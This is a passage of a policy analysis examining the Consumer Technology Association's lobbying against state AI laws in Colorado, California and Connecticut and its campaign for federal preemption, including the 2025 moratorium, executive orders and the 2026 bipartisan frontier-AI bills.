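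Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. The employer in the example must tell applicants that it uses the software and explain a rejection within 30 days. Rejected applicants can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer no longer needs a risk-management program or an impact assessment, and no longer has a special duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

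The bill had wide support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that the ACLU of Colorado, disability advocates and the Colorado Technology Association, which is separate from Shapiro's group, all spoke for it at a May hearing. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Rodriguez calling his own 2024 law "pretty aggressive".

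Shapiro was right that the Act needed changes. He wanted the 2027 start date and the end of impact assessments, and he got both. It is hard to say how much CTA contributed, because the governor and most of the industry wanted changes in the same direction, and a federal lawsuit added pressure for them.

In July, after Shapiro had stepped down as chief executive, the Consumer Technology Association commented on the rules that Weiser had to write. Its *Comments on Rulemaking for The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), signed by J. David Grossman and Nabil Mai of its policy staff, asked him to exempt any tool if a person with the power to override its output had "independently reviewed" that output. In the example, the recruiter reviews 20 applications and nobody looks at the other 380. Unless the rules also required a real review of the rejected applications, this exemption could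 reopen the gap that the coalition had found in New York.

Grossman and Mai also wanted Weiser to confirm that the law protects only Colorado residents. That would be difficult, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly includes anyone a company evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado.

Weiser's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the new version of Colorado's law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the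 FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

### The Innovation Scorecard

In its letters to Colorado and California, CTA included a warning about its Innovation Scorecard, which grades the states every two years in 11 categories, such as telehealth, skilled workforce and small-business activity. In 2025 CTA rated Colorado an "Innovation Adopter", and Shapiro called its scores "mixed but mostly positive".

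In his May 2025 letter to Polis, Shapiro said only that Colorado's approach to AI would "likely influence" future grades. By August he and Fabrizio were telling Rodriguez that the state's ranking would probably fall if the Act wasn't fixed or delayed. They had given Newsom the same warning earlier that month. The Scorecard did not yet cover AI laws, but Grossman and Mai wrote in 2026 that the 2027 edition would.

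This use of the Scorecard is circular. If CTA marks a state down for passing a law that CTA opposes, the lower grade reflects only that opposition and is not evidence that the state has lost startups or jobs. California has since enacted SB 53 and AB 853, two of the five bills named in the warning to Newsom, so the 2027 edition will show whether CTA follows through.

### Bills in California and Connecticut

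The other California bills in the August 2025 letter to Newsom dealt with how companies use AI. One of them, AB 1018, resembled Colorado's Act. CTA called the bill's definitions vague and cited Colorado's "contentious process" of repairing its law as a warning, although the industry took part in that process. The bill stalled in the state Senate that September.

SB 7 would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to manage and discipline workers. CTA cited a California Chamber of Commerce estimate that the bill could cost up to $1 billion, and said it might cover software for tasks as simple as scheduling. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, also objecting that it covered innocuous tools. Employers will still face new rules when California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

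SB 503 addressed bias in health-care AI. CTA opposed an amendment requiring third-party audits, for much the same reasons as with SB 53, and said the cost would burden small providers most. The bill did not pass in 2025. A limited search did not show what happened to it or to AB 1018 in 2026.

Shapiro and Fabrizio made a similar case in Connecticut. In a Consumer Technology Association (2026) letter of 29 April 2026, they asked a House leader to amend SB 5, a broad bill covering subjects from catastrophic risk to employment. They suggested that Connecticut first see how the frontier-model laws in California and New York work. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the idea that state laws are useful experiments, a common argument for letting states legislate. Both chambers had passed the bill by 1 May, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

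### Voluntary standards in place of law

CTA offered an alternative when it opposed AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The law concerns provenance data, a record attached to a photo, video or sound file that shows where the file came from and whether AI made or altered it. From 2027, large online platforms must look for this data and show it to users. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed it in what they record.

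In the letter to Newsom, Shapiro and Fabrizio called the bill "well intentioned, but premature". They pointed to ANSI/CTA-2125, a CTA standard meant to give companies a consistent way to detect and label AI-generated media. ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which accredits groups such as CTA to write standards. Companies and other interested parties draft the text in a committee, invite public comment, respond to objections and vote. The institute checks that the process was open and balanced, but does not test whether the standard works.

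CTA had published seven AI standards by May 2024, including shared definitions of AI terms, guidelines for trustworthy AI systems, and a standard on trust in health-care AI. Common definitions help firms that buy and sell AI products, and a committee can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

The letter to Newsom doesn't name any company that uses ANSI/CTA-2125. A rival specification, Content Credentials, has better-known adopters, including Google, Samsung and Sony, all of them CTA members. Even a popular standard binds only the companies that choose to follow it. Nobody can fine a platform for ignoring one, and the existence of a standard doesn't give a rejected job applicant the right to an explanation.

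Law and voluntary standards can also work together. Colorado's 2024 Act gave a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognized risk-management framework. AB 853 requires platforms to detect provenance data only if it follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. This addresses part of CTA's complaint that platforms and camera makers cannot trace content they did not create, because a platform has to read a label already in the file and a camera maker has to label only what its own device records.

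## The campaign for one federal law in place of state AI laws

CTA wants more than voluntary standards for AI. It has also asked Congress for a federal AI law, provided that the law overrides state AI laws (known as preemption). Shapiro and Fabrizio have been much clearer about what such a law should remove than about what it should require.

### What CTA wants in the law

CTA (2023) announced a national AI policy framework in September 2023 and published it the following month. The fullest account is *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* (Shapiro, 2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that November as CTA's president and chief executive.

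The framework borrows from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would set general governance requirements for companies and divide responsibilities according to whether a company develops, deploys or "implements" an AI system. Companies could choose measures that suit their systems' risks. A company that complied with an accepted risk-management standard would get a safe harbor, or legal protection. It could certify its own compliance or have an outside body do so.

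Fabrizio restated this framework in September 2025, when she told Congress that developers should meet baseline expectations. She also asked for principles instead of "prescriptive checklists" and for limits on speculative lawsuits.

So CTA would accept some binding duties to manage risk, test systems and keep records. But neither Shapiro nor Fabrizio said who would enforce them, what the penalties would be or which lawsuits the safe harbor would block. The NIST guidance also lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, which leaves much the same gap in safety standards that CTA had criticized in SB 1047. Under CTA's version, though, a company that guessed wrong might be immune.

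CTA has backed at least one bill that would have placed real duties on companies. Fellinger records that the group endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023. The bill, which never became law, would have required companies to report to the Commerce Department on high-impact uses of AI and to certify that their most critical systems met federal standards.

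In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, among other provisions. Shapiro did not mention it in his Senate statement nine days later. An undated CTA summary lists comments CTA sent NIST on tasks the order assigned, but a limited search found no CTA statement on the order itself.

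### The ten-year moratorium

On 19 April 2024, Shapiro, CTA's chief executive, asked Congress for "appropriate, effective, and preemptive national rules for AI" (CTA, 2024). He wanted Congress to set national rules and preempt state laws together, but a year later CTA was willing to accept preemption before the national rules were in place.

In May 2025 a House committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In the Entrepreneur Council's letter to the Speaker, the Consumer Technology Association said the pause "does not mean abdicating oversight", because existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would still apply while Congress wrote a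 framework.

Shapiro made the same case in a letter to the Senate's leaders dated 24 June (CTA, 2025). He wrote that states could still act, for example against deception or discrimination, "so long as they do so in technology-neutral ways". That exception would have covered a good deal, since an employer who discriminates breaks the law with or without software. But it would have been little use for frontier models, because no technology-neutral law requires a developer to report that a model has escaped its control.

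The moratorium also set no deadline for Congress to agree on a framework, so even if it never did, the states would have been unable to enforce their laws until 2035. Senators tried to save the provision by cutting it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Fabrizio asked a House subcommittee for the full ten years again that September.

In an October 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, Shapiro praised the White House's AI Action Plan and endorsed Trump's call for a federal law to override state regulation. He wrote that the Biden administration had "viewed AI development as a problem to be managed". Eleven months earlier, he had called the federal approach under both Trump and Biden "very reasonable".

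### From an executive order to a bipartisan draft

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

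In a statement from CTA (2025) the same day, Shapiro said the order gave innovators "the breathing room to build boldly and responsibly". But the order left every state AI law in force, because a president cannot repeal state laws. It provided for lawsuits instead, like the one over Colorado's Act that the Justice Department later moved to join.

Shapiro's next request was more modest. In January 2026, as executive chair and chief executive, he signed a letter to Congress with more than 40 other organizations, most of them free-market groups. Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, also signed. The letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asks for a "targeted" approach that "temporarily preempts certain state laws". It does not list the laws or give a duration, so it is hard to tell how far Shapiro had moved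 from the moratorium.

In March the White House sent Congress its own framework. It would override many state laws on AI development and on the use of AI for activities that are legal without AI, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. States could still protect children, punish fraud and decide how their own agencies use AI. In an unsigned statement, CTA (2026) welcomed "one rulebook for AI" and agreed that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated.

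Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious bipartisan proposal in June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Fabrizio, who had become chief executive a month earlier, said in a statement from CTA (2026) that the draft "helps advance the conversation", but she did not mention audits.

The draft would require a large frontier developer to hire a federally licensed organization, within a year of enactment and every six months after that, to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. These audits would start sooner than the ones CTA opposed in SB 53, occur twice as often and cover more. Licensing would answer CTA's complaint that auditors had no agreed standards, but it would not produce enough auditors within a year.

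Fabrizio welcomed a draft but did not endorse every clause. Still, CTA's tone was very different from that of its letters to officials in California and New York, which suggests that it objects less to audits when the same bill preempts state laws.

The preemption was narrow. It would have lasted three years and covered only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft would have turned the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal ones (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). It would also have replaced part of a California law on watermarking with voluntary NIST standards, which is close to what CTA wanted in the dispute over provenance data. But it would have preserved state laws on how companies use AI, so most of Colorado's law would probably have survived. FPF warns, however, that developing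 a system is hard to distinguish from deploying it.

### The thousand bills

CTA's most repeated statistic is the number of state AI bills. It cited "more than 1000" in May 2025 and "more than 1200 conflicting bills" in December, when Shapiro added that states had passed over 100 of them that year. He had conceded in the October op-ed that "they were not all passed into law".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes preemption, gave a roughly similar count of around 100 enacted measures in 38 states.

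No published count seems to show how many of the enacted laws bind AI developers. Trahan's office gives a partial answer in its list of laws that the draft would absorb or override, which shows what the sponsors regarded as regulation of model development. The list names five laws from three states, only two of them enacted in 2025. It is not exhaustive, and laws on AI use, like Colorado's, can also put duties on developers, but a company that builds models has far fewer than a hundred new laws to obey.

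Shapiro also called the bills "conflicting", but his June letter and December statement give no example of two laws that a company could not obey at the same time. His op-ed quotes Trump as saying that "the most restrictive one will be the one that rules". If that is right, a company can satisfy every state by meeting the strictest standard, and its complaint is about how strict that standard is rather than a conflict between laws.

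The January coalition letter makes a better argument, warning that a few states could end up setting national policy, which "undermines democratic accountability". A Texan cannot vote out a California legislator whose rules shape the chatbot she uses. This objection is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the image of a 50-state maze. If California sets the standard for everyone, companies mostly have one set of rules to follow and are objecting to who wrote it.

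### The burden on small firms

Reading a new statute costs a company of ten people about as much as a company of ten thousand, so differing state laws burden small firms more. The Entrepreneur Council argued that only the largest companies could afford to follow 50 sets of rules, and that the moratorium would therefore disadvantage those companies rather than favor them.

California's AB 2013, which Shapiro did not use in his June letter, is the best example of a state AI law that affects small companies. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest laboratories. Trahan and Obernolte proposed to override it for that reason. The frontier-model laws, by contrast, mostly exempt small companies.

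A size threshold would help a small firm more than preemption would, because it would remove the firm's duty to comply as well as the cost of comparing state laws. Yet CTA has not asked for one in its own framework, which "applies to organizations of all shapes and sizes" (CTA staff, 2025).

Reliable figures on the burden are scarce. In his 2023 statement, Shapiro cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that the lack of a federal privacy law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses paying over $200 billion of it. For AI, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions. Neither estimate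 measures what a startup now spends complying with state AI laws.

### The internet of the 1990s

Shapiro told the Senate's leaders that in the 1990s "Congress preempted patchwork regulation of the internet". He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, and the Entrepreneur Council added the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Both laws overrode state laws, but on much narrower subjects.

The 1996 Act stopped states and cities from keeping companies out of the telephone business. It expressly let states keep protecting consumers and public safety, and it had state commissions settle disputes between rival phone companies. It also included Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Section 230 is a real precedent for CTA's campaign, and Shapiro cited it in 2023 as a model for protecting AI companies from lawsuits.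 But it dealt with one kind of liability and left states free to regulate much else online.

The 1998 Act dealt only with taxes. For three years, it barred new state and local taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. States went on to pass their own laws on spam, data breaches and online privacy while the American internet industry became dominant worldwide. This history supports targeted preemption far better than a ban on nearly all state AI laws.

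It also gives states a reason to distrust a temporary one. Congress kept extending the tax moratorium and made it permanent in 2016.

### Competition with China

Shapiro warned in his June 2025 letter that China has "a centralized AI strategy" and that a patchwork of state laws would leave America behind. Losing a lead in AI to an authoritarian government is a serious danger, and many people who favor regulation also worry about it.

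The argument does not connect that danger to the state laws in question. Publishing a safety policy or explaining a rejected job application costs an AI laboratory very little compared with what it spends on chips. China also regulates AI, and Shapiro told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese regulation "imposes significant obligations" on companies and users. If China is catching up under those rules, regulation alone does not determine who leads in AI.

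The argument about China, like the example of Europe, supports light rules at every level of government, but CTA uses it to argue that the federal government should set the rules instead of the states.

### The case for keeping state laws

Many industries already operate under differing state laws. States are the main regulators of insurance, and a company that sells policies nationwide must follow the rules of every state. Technology companies face differing state laws on telling customers about data breaches. Every state has such a law, with different deadlines and definitions, and Congress has never replaced them with one national rule. Companies dislike this arrangement but continue to store data under it.

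Shapiro answers that "technology is borderless". He has a point, because a small insurer can choose to sell in one state, while an app reaches all 50 on its first day. That is a reason to want a good national law, but it does not show that having no law is better than having several state laws.

Critics focus most on this last point because Congress has passed no substitute. In a June letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), the signers said they were "not against a national approach" but wanted a federal floor that states could build on. They argued that Congress should leave state laws in place until it offers stronger protections than those laws do. Three months later, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for the same kind of floor, with binding safety standards and mandatory independent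 audits.

Congress failed to pass AI rules before the states had any, and it still has not passed the privacy law that CTA wants. That record gives little support to a reply CTA could make, that state laws take the pressure off Congress to act. A moratorium would have removed the companies' main reason to bargain for a federal law, because they would already have had the part they wanted most.

### The company heads who asked for restraint

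On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies need to pace model development or risk disaster. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction "correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Associated Press reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk were also seeking more government oversight (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, ABC News, 2026). Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

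These men run the companies that frontier-model laws cover, and they asked for more restraint than SB 53 imposes. Shapiro has argued that developers need room to move faster. Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis co-founded, is a CTA member, so the association's position no longer matches what some of the most affected people say in public.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, suggested that the call might be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by big companies to use rules to hold back their rivals. Amodei conceded part of the argument about China, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows, or Chinese projects would overtake them. But he was discussing a slowdown in building models, which would be a far greater burden than the reports and audits that CTA has fought.

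The episode is weaker evidence on whether states should write the rules. Musk's xAI had sued that April to block Colorado's Act, so a company head can want more oversight without wanting it from a state.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely. Even those numbers fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Democrats who want strict rules will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Republicans will now need Democratic votes to pass preemption. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this situation as an opening for a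 light federal law.

Nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 considered AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

The most important federal bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from the frontier-model part of their draft and introduced in July. It kept the independent audits and narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses. The narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. On 19 November Trahan announced a further rewrite that would make the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not yet released the full text.

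Shapiro rejected that arrangement for privacy law in 2023, when he told the Senate that letting states add requirements "will confuse consumers and developers". If Congress passes the bill with a floor, large developers will have to undergo federal audits and still obey any stricter law in California, New York or Illinois.
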